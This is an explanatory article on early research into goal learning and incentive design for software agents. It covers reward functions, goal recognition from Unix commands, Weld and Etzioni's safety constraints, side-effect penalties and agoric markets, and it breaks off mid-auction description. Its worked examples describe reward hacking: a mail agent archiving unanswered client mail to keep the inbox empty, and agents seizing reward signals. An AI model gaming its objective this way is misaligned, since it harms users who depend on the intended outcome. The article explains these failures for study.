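# Goal Learning and Incentive Design for Software Agents: The Early Research and What It Led To

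## Background: agents, objectives and two ways to get intended behaviour

Goal learning and incentive design are two ways to get a computer program to do what a person intends when nobody can write out every step in advance. Goal learning means inferring the person's goal from their behaviour. Incentive design means arranging rewards, prices or rules so that a program pursuing its own objective produces the intended result. Computer scientists began working on both between the late 1980s and the end of the 1990s, mostly with ordinary software in mind. Few of them called the work AI safety, a name that became common for it only in the 2010s.

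A software agent is a program that chooses actions in a computing environment on someone's behalf. A program that reads incoming mail and decides which messages to answer, file or leave alone is a clear example, while a spell-checker that underlines a word barely qualifies. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, define agents more broadly as systems that "perceive and act in some environment", which includes robots.

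### A mail agent and its objective

Suppose an office worker has such a mail agent, and her inbox holds one message, from a client who wants a delivery date. Every hour the agent can wait, archive the message, or draft a reply for her to approve. She is busy, so if the agent drafts a reply, there is an even chance that she approves it that hour and it goes out. Otherwise the message stays in the inbox.

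The standard way to write this down is a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with five parts.

- The states are the situations that can arise. Here there are three: open (the message is in the inbox), answered (the reply has gone and the message is filed) and buried (the message is in the archive and the client has heard nothing).
- The actions are wait, archive and draft.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. From open, drafting leads to answered with probability 0.5 and back to open with probability 0.5. Archiving leads to buried with probability 1. Answered and buried never change.
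- The reward function assigns a number to each state or action. The designer of this agent takes an empty inbox as the sign of work done, and so sets a reward of 1 for every hour that ends with the inbox empty and 0 for every other hour.
- The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Here γ is 0.9.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. If the worker became more likely to approve after seeing three drafts, the designer would have to include the number of drafts seen in the state.

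A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each brings in, discounting the later ones. The sum is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Under the policy "archive at once", the inbox is empty from the first hour onwards, and the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Let V be the expected return of the policy "keep drafting until she approves". With probability 0.5 the worker approves this hour, and the return is 10, as with archiving. With probability 0.5 she does not, so the reward for this hour is 0 and the agent faces the same situation an hour later, which gives an expected return of 0.9 × V. So V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 9.09. The policy of waiting for ever has a return of 0.

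The best policy under this reward function is therefore to archive the client's message. Making the agent more patient by raising γ does not change this, because archiving returns (2 − γ) times as much as drafting for every γ below 1.

A reward function differs from both a goal and a utility function. A goal, in the plain sense, is a condition that an outcome either meets or fails, such as "the client has a date by five o'clock". A utility function ranks outcomes, or whole histories, by giving each a number. A prompt and correct reply might get 10, a late one 6 and a reply with the wrong date −20. The worker's preferences can have this form even if the agent never receives a number. A reward function supplies the numbers that a learning agent is trained to accumulate. The difference matters once an agent can tamper with the source of its reward. Altering the counter of empty hours could raise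 the reward, but it would not raise a utility that depends on what happens to the client.

### What the designer wants, what the objective rewards, what the agent does

In the mail example, the designer wants clients to get answers, but the objective rewards an empty inbox, so the agent archives messages without answering them. This objective is misspecified, meaning that an agent that pursues it well produces results the designer did not intend. Researchers now use the term reward hacking for what the agent does when it scores highly on the stated reward without doing the intended task.

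An agent can also fall short of its stated objective because of too little training, a bug or a wrong model of the environment. Such a failure can happen to produce the intended behaviour. A half-trained mail agent that has never tried the archive action keeps drafting replies and scores 9.09, and the client hears back. Further training would raise its score by teaching it to archive instead, which would lose the client.

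Russell and colleagues borrow older software engineering terms for much of this. Verification is the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". An agent with such a proof can still do harm, because φ may be false or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Suppose ψ is "every client gets a reply within a day" and φ includes "the worker reads each draft before approving it". If she takes a week off, φ is false and ψ fails. If she approves drafts without reading them, every client still gets a reply within a day, but some replies have the wrong date.

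For that last case, Russell and colleagues use an example from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its dirt container. It best follows the instruction by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over. The fix is to require a clean floor instead. No proof could have caught the mistake, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check a requirement against.

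The mail agent's reward can be fixed in a similar way. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each hour in which the client has a reply, the reward for archiving drops to 0, while the reward for drafting stays at 9.09. This works for one client and one message. With a full inbox, the same rule also rewards replies to newsletters and two-word replies that settle nothing. The designer can keep patching the rule, but each patch depends on someone having foreseen the problem.

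### Learning the objective, or designing around it

One response is to have the program infer the reward function from the worker's behaviour instead of having a designer write it by hand. The program might watch her for a month and see that she answers clients within the hour, leaves internal mail until the afternoon and archives newsletters unread. Given a model of the inbox, it can then search for a reward function that explains those choices. The data rule out the designer's mistaken empty-inbox reward, since somebody with that objective would have archived everything on the first morning.

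The program still has not established what she cares about. She may answer clients promptly because she cares about them, or because her manager measures response times, and the two explanations imply different behaviour once the manager stops measuring. The inference also depends on an assumption about how well she chooses. If the program assumes she plans perfectly, it will treat a message she forgot as one she did not care about.

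The other response is to change the agent's surroundings and leave its objective alone. Sometimes this is the designer's only option, because the agents belong to other people. Suppose a dozen mail agents compete to book the same meeting room for their owners, each reporting urgency on a scale of one to ten. Every agent that serves its owner well will report ten, so the reports will carry no information. Charging for the room makes exaggeration costly, and the right charge makes an honest report each agent's best move. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. Writing a better reward function for a single agent is also incentive design in a looser sense, because it changes which action scores best.

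Goal learning and incentive design leave different problems unsolved. A program that has inferred one worker's goal perfectly still has no way to divide a meeting room among twelve people. A booking rule can divide the room, but somebody must first decide what a good division is, and the rule doesn't check whether each agent has the right objective. If an agent is wrong about what its owner wants, its report will be wrong even if it reports honestly.

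### Separate communities and a later label

People working on these questions belonged to separate research communities, and others applied the label "early AI safety thread" afterwards. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 paper on keeping software agents from doing harm came out in a technical report series for AI researchers. Stuart Russell proposed recovering a reward function from behaviour at a 1998 conference on computational learning theory. Mechanism design belonged to economics. Weld and Etzioni already used the word "safe", arguing that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe, but there was no field called AI safety. In February 2016, the Future of Life Institute still referred to "the new field of AI safety research" in its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

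The main dates are these:

- 1988: Mark Miller and Eric Drexler propose markets in which programs buy and sell computing resources.
- 1994: Weld and Etzioni publish their paper on safe software agents.
- 1998: Russell proposes inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. He and Andrew Ng publish algorithms for it in 2000.
- 2011: Daniel Dewey describes value learners, agents that are uncertain which utility function they should serve.
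- January 2015: an open letter calls for research on robust and beneficial AI, with the document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark as its basis.
- July 2015: the Future of Life Institute announces grants to 37 research teams.
- 2016: Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues publish *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.
- 2017: Paul Christiano and colleagues train agents on a reward model, a learned predictor of human judgements.

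### How the strands came together in 2015

The research-priorities document grew out of a 2015 conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", whose attendees contributed to the draft. The open letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time *AI Magazine* printed the document that winter. Most of the document covers other topics, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and computer security. Goal learning appears under long-term validity, at the end of a short argument. Russell and colleagues argue that writing out human preferences for an agent that acts across many domains may not be practical, and give the example of a utility function that covers an entire body of law. They also expect that very capable agents trained by reward would try to manipulate or seize their reward signals, an effect similar to Goodhart's law, which says that a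 measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They therefore turn to systems that acquire values while running, and suggest that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach".

The document discusses economics only in terms of labour markets, inequality and policy, and does not mention mechanism design. Its acknowledgements list David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist who works on mechanism design, among the people who gave feedback, but research on incentives entered the new field through the grants.

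Max Tegmark, the third author of the priorities document, headed the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation then based in Boston. After the open letter, Elon Musk pledged 10 million dollars for the kind of research it called for. The institute's call for proposals, reproduced in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, used the priorities document's headings of verification, validity, security and control, and excluded work aimed at making AI more capable. About 300 groups applied. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced grants of about 7 million dollars to 37 teams, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. On a later page, the institute gives the sum awarded as 6.5 million.

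In the announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute counted three projects on learning people's preferences by observing them, and named only Berkeley and Oxford as host institutions. Two of the three are easy to identify from their abstracts. Russell's project at Berkeley, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, for which the institute recommended $342,727, aimed to infer preferences while allowing for human limits. According to its summary, the fact that nobody has yet cured cancer is no evidence that people do not care about it. Owain Evans's project addressed a flaw in existing algorithms, which assume that people plan optimally. People procrastinate, act on impulse and choose worse routes than a map program would. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for this, and planned to test them by comparing the preferences they infer with those people say they have.

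Several other projects are related but don't infer a goal from behaviour in quite this way. In Christiano's project, a system would act as its human operator would have acted if consulted. Long Ouyang's project would improve programs that infer a user's intention from a few input-output examples.

Parkes's *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures*, recommended for 200,000 dollars in funding, is the clear example of the incentive approach. Parkes imagined a great many AI systems with different owners, and proposed rules that would make harmful outcomes less likely by ensuring that they were in no participant's interest. He had in mind systems built through reinforcement learning, so each agent would have a reward function and all of them would operate within a mechanism. Textbook mechanism design relies on a manager overseeing the whole system, but according to a Future of Life Institute article,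 Parkes wanted agents, such as those within an automated car, to coordinate without a mechanism making the final decisions. Michael Wellman's project on trading algorithms is related, although its abstract never uses the term "mechanism design". Wellman planned to simulate how algorithmic traders might destabilise a market, then use the results to design market rules.

Weld also received a grant, two decades after his paper with Etzioni, for work on much the same subject, planning programs that cannot tell good side effects from bad ones. His remedy was a set of social norms that the agent would not knowingly violate. These norms limit how an agent may pursue whatever goal it has, so the approach is neither goal inference nor mechanism design. Most of the 37 projects were even less related to those two approaches and dealt with formal proof, weapons policy or forecasting.

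The grants joined the two strands mainly by funding both under one heading. The only technical link between them is in Russell's abstract. He warns that when an objective is misaligned, better decision-making may make the outcome worse, as it does for the mail agent that discovers the archive action. The core of his proposed remedy was "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". Game theory is the mathematics behind mechanism design, and Russell applied it to inferring a goal, with the person and the machine as two players who can take different actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* followed in 2016 and is on the programme's list of publications. From the economic side, Parkes (2017) combined the two requirements in a talk abstract for a conference on multi-agent systems. He wrote that an economy run through software agents holds much promise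 provided that the agents represent people's preferences and the system's design captures society's values.

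## Inferring a user's goal from typed commands, and limiting how a goal is pursued

Years before Russell proposed recovering a reward function from behaviour, other researchers were writing programs that inferred a person's goals from their actions. These programs had an easier task, called goal recognition, in which the program finds which goals on a supplied list could explain the person's actions so far. Plan recognition is harder because the program must also work out the steps the person intends to take. Much of this work used the command line of an operating system such as Unix, where a person's actions are short typed lines that a program can easily log.

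### The softbot

Oren Etzioni started the Internet Softbots project at the University of Washington in the autumn of 1991. A softbot, short for "software robot", uses the same commands as a human user to work in a Unix shell, transfer files, send mail and look people up in directories. The user says what she wants, and the softbot plans how to get it. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of finding a researcher's e-mail address. Searching the directory requires the name of his institution, so the softbot first searches bibliographic databases for a technical report that includes it.

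Etzioni and Weld wanted the softbot to treat a request as a clue to the user's goal, not as a complete specification. Given the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU", the softbot runs a command that lists every Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, and asks the user to choose only if there is more than one. If she leaves out the university, the softbot asks for Mitchell's workplace or field, because finding every Mitchell on the internet would take too many resources. It does not guess from context, for example by noticing that one of the Mitchells has just written to her. Etzioni and Weld thought their framework could support such guesses but had not built this feature.

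### Ruling out goals

An agent can also learn what a user wants by observing her work. *A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer* (Lesh and Etzioni, 1995) describes a program that infers a person's goal from the Unix commands she types. She need not know that the program is monitoring her. Lesh and Etzioni hoped that an agent with such a recogniser could finish a user's task for her or suggest a better way to do it.

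The program takes four inputs:

- the commands the user has typed so far, in order;
- action schemas, which are templates for the commands she might use, each with its preconditions and effects (the schema for "cd", which changes directory, covers both "cd /papers" and "cd bin");
- goal schemas, which are templates for the goals she might have, such as "find a file named X";
- whatever the program knows about her beliefs, which may be nothing.

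The program outputs the goals it could not rule out. A goal is consistent with the commands so far if at least one plan for it begins with those commands, uses only the listed kinds of command, could succeed given what the user believes, and contains no irrelevant action. An action is relevant if one of its effects supplies something that the goal or a later action needs, and no action in between undoes that effect.

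The plan does not have to be a good one. Suppose the user types "cd /papers" and then "ls", which lists the files there. She might want to know how much disk space the directory takes up. The command "du" would tell her quickly, but she could also look up each file's size and add them up. Measuring disk space therefore remains a possible goal until she types something that doesn't fit even a clumsy plan for it.

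Checking every possible plan would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the longest plan. Lesh and Etzioni instead use a consistency graph. Its nodes are the observed commands, the action schemas (which stand for commands she has yet to type) and the goal schemas. An arrow from one node to another means that the first might support the second. The program begins with every possible arrow and then deletes whatever cannot belong to a consistent plan. The main rules are these:

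- Matching: delete an arrow if no effect of the first node supplies anything the second needs.
- Order: delete an arrow from an observed command to one that came before it.
- Prefix: delete an arrow from a future command to an observed one.
- Clobber: delete an arrow if a command in between undid the effect it relies on.
- Goal connection: delete a goal if any observed command has no path of arrows leading to it.
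- Impossible conjunct: delete a goal if the user believes that part of it is false and no available action could make that part true.
- Obsolete: delete an action schema that has no path to any remaining goal.

In the worked example, the user types "cd /papers" and then "grep motivating paper.tex", which searches paper.tex for the word "motivating". The four action schemas are cd, ls, grep and lpq, which shows a printer's queue. The three possible goals are to find a file named paper.tex, to find a file named paper.tex that contains "motivating", and to find a free printer. The program has no information about the user's beliefs.

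That makes nine nodes and 81 arrows, counting an arrow from each node to itself. On the first pass, the matching rule deletes 61 arrows, the order rule deletes the arrow from "cd /papers" to itself, and the prefix rule deletes four arrows from future cd and ls commands to the two observed commands, leaving 15. On the second pass, the goal connection rule checks whether both observed commands lead to each goal. Searching inside a file doesn't help to find a file by name or to find a printer, so the program deletes those two goals and the arrows into them. On the third pass, the obsolete rule deletes the lpq schema because it no longer leads to any goal. On the fourth pass, no rule applies, and the program returns the one remaining goal, a file named paper.tex that contains "motivating".

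The method is sound, meaning it never deletes a consistent goal, and it runs in polynomial time. It is not complete, so it may fail to delete some inconsistent goals. Soundness depends on the assumptions about the user. If she does something irrelevant, or has a goal that is not on the list, the proof doesn't guarantee that the remaining goals include her real one.

### The Unix experiment

Lesh and Etzioni tested the program on students in their department. Each student received a goal in plain English and tried to achieve it with Unix commands. The experimenters ruled out some constructs, such as pipes, which chain commands together, and removed apparent typing errors from the logs. They gave the program 22 action schemas and 249 goal schemas: 129 goals of finding a file with certain properties, 15 assorted other goals, and the 105 possible pairs of those 15. They gave it no information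 about the students' beliefs, so it could not apply the impossible conjunct rule.

The program used an average of 1.4 seconds of processor time per command on a SPARC-10 workstation. It deleted every goal that was inconsistent with the commands, but rarely narrowed the list to one.

| The student's goal | Goals left at the end | When every remaining goal shared a part |
|---|---|---|
| Find a file named "core" | More than half of 249 | Never |
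| Find a file that contains "motivating" and has a name ending in ".tex" | 37 | After four commands on average |
| Find a machine with a low load, and find out whether Etzioni is logged in to the machine "chum" | 1 | After the first command |
| Compress all large files in a directory tree | 15 | Early in the task |

Students looking for "core" used only cd and ls until they found it. Those two commands fit nearly every goal to do with files, so no analysis of the graph could have identified the students' goal from them.

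In the text search, all 37 remaining goals involved finding a file that contains some word. An agent could therefore start on that part of the task without knowing the rest, on average 12 commands before the student finished. Lesh and Etzioni call this subset convergence. It also worked for the compression task, where the 15 remaining goals were compression alone and compression paired with each of the 14 other assorted goals. The pairs remained because nothing the students typed could show that they did not also want something else, such as a free printer.

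These figures come from four goals, with two to four students for each. They show that the program is fast, but give little evidence of how often it would help in ordinary use, where users aren't assigned a goal from the list. *Goal Recognition Through Goal Graph Analysis*, a later paper on recognition without a library of plans, gives a more favourable account, also from Unix, in which the number of goals left is "usually very small". Such results depend heavily on the list. With 129 goals about finding files, many will remain possible after the user types "cd" and "ls", whereas recognition would look easy if the list had only one such goal.

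### When an action is irrelevant

The program can rule out goals because it assumes that every command serves the user's goal. If a user could type any number of irrelevant commands, no command would rule out any goal. But the assumption also causes two problems.

The recogniser works partly because its model of the computer is incomplete. Typing "cd /papers" rules out the goal of finding a free printer only because the model contains no file in /papers that lists printers. If it did, the command could be a step towards finding a free printer. Lesh and Etzioni concede that in a complete model most actions can contribute to most goals. A more complete model would therefore make the recogniser less effective, unless its designers added a stronger assumption about how people plan.

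The other problem is that people do irrelevant things. Suppose the user in the worked example habitually checks the printer queue, and types "lpq" between her two commands. Lpq supports only the goal of finding a free printer, and grep supports only the goal of finding the file that contains "motivating". No goal on the list now has a path from every command, so the program deletes all three goals, including the right one. Lesh and Etzioni's procedure for users who pursue several goals at once tries pairs of goals if every single goal fails. Here it would find exactly one pair that fits, and wrongly conclude that she wants both the file and a printer.

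Lesh later tried to have the recogniser learn such habits. *Adaptive Goal Recognition* (Lesh, 1997) uses "background goals", which a person may pursue at any time, whatever their main task. If "have cash" is a background goal, the recogniser won't treat a stop at a cash machine as part of the person's main task. A background goal of knowing the state of the print queue would handle the lpq habit in the same way. But each background goal makes the recogniser ignore some evidence, and with enough of them it would never identify a goal.

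Lesh's algorithm, Adapt, uses a log of one person's past work to choose the adjustments. It tries adding or removing one adjustment at a time, keeps whichever change scores best on the log, and stops when no change helps. The log does not record what the person was trying to do, so Adapt treats a goal as a prediction. If the recogniser has seen six of 15 actions and predicts the goal "compress all large files", it counts as correct if the other nine actions complete the compression. Lesh scores a recogniser on accuracy, the chance that a goal it predicts is correct, and coverage, the chance that it predicts one at all, and proves that there is a trade-off between them.

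He tested the algorithm on Toast, a simulated kitchen agent that cooks omelettes and sets tables. He gave Toast random habits, such as washing a spatula for no reason. When three such habits made up 29 per cent of Toast's actions, the original recogniser identified about 20 per cent of its goals and was wrong about roughly 40 per cent. After training, it identified 80 per cent and was never wrong. Toast stopped working whenever the recogniser identified the right goal, on the assumption that a helper would finish the job, and its average number of actions per goal fell from 21.4 to 8.95.

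That is a large gain, but the irrelevant actions were easy to handle because Toast repeats the same few habits. Performance fell as Lesh added more habits. Treating goals as predictions also causes a problem with real people. If someone tries to compress her files and gives up, Adapt counts "compress the files" as a wrong guess, although that was what she wanted. When Toast abandoned a fifth of its tasks halfway through in the training data, correct identifications fell from 82 to 63 per cent, even with 400 training examples. The recogniser still made no wrong guesses, but it more often named no goal.

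### Choosing among the goals that remain

Deleting inconsistent goals leaves a list, and a helper often has to pick from it. Researchers have tried several assumptions for doing so.

Henry Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991) describes a recogniser that starts from a library of activities and the steps that make them up. The recogniser assumes that the library is complete, so every step it observes must belong to some activity in it. It also assumes that the person is doing as few separate activities as possible, so it deduces whatever is common to all the explanations with the fewest activities.

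In Kautz's introductory example, the library has four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Somebody gets a gun, so they are either hunting or robbing a bank. Then they go to a bank. They could be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip, but the recogniser infers a robbery because that explains both actions with one activity instead of two. If robbery has already been ruled out, it infers hunting and cashing a cheque. The example also shows the problem with assuming the fewest activities, since a hunter who stops for cash is surely more common than a bank robber. Kautz acknowledges that a probabilistic method can take account of how likely each plan is before any actions are observed, which his logic cannot.

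The assumption works better with typed commands. Suppose a user types "copy foo bar", "copy jack sprat" and "delete foo", and the system's library contains two activities, renaming a file and modifying one. A user can rename a file with the move command or by copying it and deleting the original. She can modify a file by copying it as a backup, editing the original and deleting the backup. Deleting foo can't be part of the same activity as copying jack, because foo is neither jack nor sprat. If the user is carrying out only two activities, the deletion must belong with the first copy. It can't complete a modification, which would end with deleting the backup, bar. So the user has renamed foo to bar, and the purpose of the second copy is still unknown. The system can now advise her that "move" would have renamed the file in one step.

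Such a recogniser can only identify ways of doing things that somebody has put in its library, which suits what Kautz calls "stereotypical behavior". Lesh and Etzioni's program needs no library because it works out how commands could combine. They note that a library might need up to 2ⁿ composite activities for n kinds of command, which is about four million for their 22 commands. In exchange, they gave up some of the detail a library can express, such as arbitrary constraints between the steps of a plan.

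A much stronger assumption is that the person plans perfectly. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, keep a goal only if some cheapest plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order. To check, they compare two numbers, both of which an ordinary planning program can compute:

c(G) = the cost of the cheapest plan for goal G

c(G + O) = the cost of the cheapest plan for G that also includes the observed actions O, in order

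A goal remains possible if the shortest plan for reaching it gets no longer when it must include the observed actions. In one example, someone is rearranging six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". They take T off A, take R off E, and then pick T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. When the plan must include the three observed actions, "year" and "yeast" take more than 14 but "tray" still takes 14, so the word must be "tray".

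On a larger set of block problems with about 20 possible words each, observing a tenth of the actions narrowed the list to 10.3 words on average, and observing the full sequence narrowed it to 1.24. The exact calculation took around 20 minutes or more per problem. An approximation without search took less than half a second, and its lists overlapped with the exact ones by 74 to 94 per cent.

Ramírez and Geffner drew the observed actions from optimal plans, so their tests could not show what happens when a person plans badly. In the disk-space example, a user who types "ls" and adds up the file sizes is not following the cheapest plan, and their criterion would delete her real goal. They suggest a gentler rule as an extension. For each goal, take the difference between the two costs:

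Δ(G) = c(G + O) − c(G)

A larger difference means that a person pursuing G has strayed further from the best plan for it, so G is less probable. A clumsy user would then make her goal seem less probable without ruling it out. How much to lower the probability depends on how badly people plan, a problem that also arises when inferring a reward function.

Counting what people actually do avoids the need to assume that they plan well. Blaylock and Allen (2004), in *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition*, collected 457 successful sessions from Linux users at the University of Rochester, covering 19 kinds of goal. They scored each goal by how common it was, multiplied by how often people with that goal typed each command after the one before:

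score(G) = P(G) × P(a₁ | G) × P(a₂ | a₁, G) × P(a₃ | a₂, G) × …

The recogniser guessed only when its confidence passed a threshold. Its single best guess was right 35.1 per cent of the time, and it gave a correct answer at 23.6 per cent of the points where it could have guessed. When Blaylock and Allen allowed it to name two goals, the figures rose to 66.7 and 39.2 per cent. Some errors came from users, one of whom searched for a file with a command that searches for text. Others came from goals that look alike or contain one another. For example, a user must find files before moving them by name, and the recogniser often mistook finding the files for the user's goal. The figures were low even though the users were skilled and had clear, assigned tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about letting an agent act on its best guess.

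In the more recent *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) address problems where the possible goals and the environment keep changing. They use reinforcement learning to train policies that take a goal as an input, so that the recogniser can adapt quickly to a new task.

### Getting the goal right and doing damage

A softbot that has correctly identified its user's goal can still harm her while achieving it. Suppose she asks it to reduce disk usage below 90 per cent. It could achieve this by deleting the LaTeX files that contain her papers, without backing them up to tape, which brings usage down to 85 per cent. A planner that guarantees success doesn't prevent this, because many plans achieve the goal and they differ in their side effects.

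This is one of two examples that open *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). In the other, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of this rule that a planning program could apply with a reasonable amount of computation.

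They considered giving the agent a utility function over states of the world. That would let it weigh a lost file against a full disk, but it would also have to search for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They chose to state limits instead, and the agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and stays within those limits.

The limits come in two kinds. A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ describe the world before the agent starts, Wⱼ the world after its j-th action and Wₙ the world at the end. Let C be the condition and θ any way of filling in its variables, such as the name of a particular file. The symbol ⊨ means that the condition on its right follows from what is on its left. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every step j:

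if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The agent therefore doesn't have to fix violations that existed before it started. If the condition is that nobody else can read Gore's files, and one of them is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable but must not expose any others. This means the constraints can't contradict each other, because the agent can always satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

A restore constraint is weaker. The agent may make the condition false along the way, but must put it right by the end, unless the user's goal G requires otherwise:

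if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

An agent that searches old mail may have to decompress the files first, and the constraint restore(compressed(f)) requires it to compress them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it obeys its dont-disturb constraints and tidy if it obeys its restore constraints.

Dont-disturb constraints strictly override the user's goal, which in turn overrides restore constraints. The agent refuses to free up disk space if the only way is to delete irreplaceable papers, but it will carry out an order even if that means leaving a file uncompressed.

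### Deleting paper.tex

To keep a plan safe, the planner checks each action before adding it. For every effect of the action and every dont-disturb constraint, it works out under what circumstances the effect would break the constraint. If there are any, it must do one of four things:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing, and the planner can add it.
- Confront: if the action has the effect only under some condition, the planner can add it and make sure that the condition is false when the action runs.
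- Evade: the planner can add the action along with other steps that stop the effect from breaking the constraint.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the constraint is dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)), which requires anything now on tape or disk to remain on at least one of them. The softbot has to reduce disk usage and considers "rm paper.tex", which deletes the file. Deletion makes isa(paper.tex, file) false, so it would violate the constraint unless the file is on tape.

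The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists at the start, and it can't confront the effect, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade by copying paper.tex to tape and then deleting the original to free the space, or it can refuse and look for something else to delete.

The check takes little time, which grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. Its influence on the whole search is harder to predict. Ruling out actions can shorten the search, but it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or even run forever.

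The planner enforces tidiness in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, then adds goals to clean up whatever the plan has disturbed. This can fail if the first phase chooses an action that makes an irreparable mess when another action would have made none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they say it may be rare because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Deletion is an obvious exception, so it needs the stronger kind of constraint.

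### What the constraints leave out

Somebody has to write the constraints, and they protect only what that person includes. The tape constraint requires paper.tex to exist as a file but places no condition on its contents. A softbot could reduce disk usage by overwriting the file with an empty one of the same name, and the planner would find no violation. The user could add a constraint on the contents, but she would then be patching rules one at a time, like the designer of the mail agent's reward function.

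Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their method is also limited by its assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that each action has a predictable result, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The last assumption doesn't hold on a computer that people are using. If the user saves a new file after the softbot starts work, that file was on neither disk nor tape in W₀. The condition was therefore false for that file at the start, so the constraint doesn't forbid the softbot to delete it.

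The assumption of complete information also fits the softbot badly. Etzioni and Weld describe its knowledge of people on the internet as "radically incomplete", and its ability to plan despite such gaps was one of its main attractions. The safety method therefore relied on conditions that its intended agent didn't meet. In July 1994, Etzioni and Weld described these ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented".

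They also wanted the softbot to be thrifty with valuable resources and vigilant in stopping people from harming themselves. A prompt that asks "Do you really want to delete all your files?" is a simple form of vigilance. They thought users would find the full version extremely annoying. They saw a deeper problem in that an agent that doesn't know what other people are trying to do might tidy away something they are still using. A goal recogniser could supply only some of that knowledge. Weld and Etzioni had no way to tell when a person has finished a task, and a year later Lesh and Etzioni listed the same question among those they had not addressed.

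### Measuring side effects without a list

Later researchers tried to do without a list of protected conditions. They gave the agent a general penalty for changing the world, so that it maximises

reward − λ × (change from a baseline)

where the baseline might be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets how much the change counts. The difficulty is in measuring change. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, published in 2020, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

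A penalty on reachability is large for deleting the only copy of paper.tex, because no later action can bring the file back. It is small for compressing the file, because the agent can decompress it. Emptying the file is penalized as heavily as deleting it, which closes the loophole in the tape constraint even if nobody anticipated it. The penalty also replaces the strict order of priority, so the designer has to choose λ. If λ is too low, the softbot deletes the paper whenever the disk is full enough, and if it is too high, the softbot leaves the disk full.

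Irreversibility is also only a rough guide to harm. A deleted log file that nobody will ever read is as impossible to recover as a deleted paper, and a simple reachability penalty treats the two losses alike. To tell them apart, the agent needs information about what people value. Weld proposed in his 2015 project to supply this information in the form of social norms.

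## Markets and auctions among programs

Weld and Etzioni's constraints govern one softbot working for one user. They do not resolve conflicts between programs with different owners that need the same processor or memory, because one program could obey its constraints and still leave the others with nothing. In two 1988 papers, *Markets and Computation* and *Incentive Engineering*, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler had already proposed that programs settle such conflicts by buying and selling the computer's resources among themselves.

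Agoric systems take their name from the agora, the Greek marketplace. The owners of processors and memory charge the programs that use them. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, and may add a royalty. The human user ends up paying for everything. If she owns the machine and all the software, she is only paying herself, and the purpose of the payments is the information that prices provide.

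Miller and Drexler took their argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices summarise knowledge that no central planner could collect. An operating system's fixed rules cannot reflect that a payroll run matters more than a backup this afternoon, but in a market the payroll program's owner bids more. A program then needs only the simple local rule of selling its output for more than its inputs cost.

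Such a market depends on encapsulation, which means that no program can read or alter another's contents without consent. Each program must also pay for the resources it uses. Miller and Drexler saw an advantage over human markets, because a computer can rule out violations that a legal system can only punish.

### The processor auction

A processor divides its time into short slices and gives each slice to one program. Miller and Drexler wanted to auction the slices. In the obvious version, every waiting program posts a bid and the highest bidder runs. But a program can't raise its bid while it isn't running, a problem they compared to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". If the price stays above its bid, the program will wait forever.

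Their solution was to have the bids rise by themselves, as if on escalators:

1. A program that is about to wait places a starting bid, chooses how fast the bid will rise, and gives the auction house access to an account.
2. While the program waits, its bid grows: bid = starting bid + rate × time waited.
3. At the start of each slice, the auction house finds the highest and second-highest bids.
4. The highest bidder gets the slice and pays the second-highest bid.
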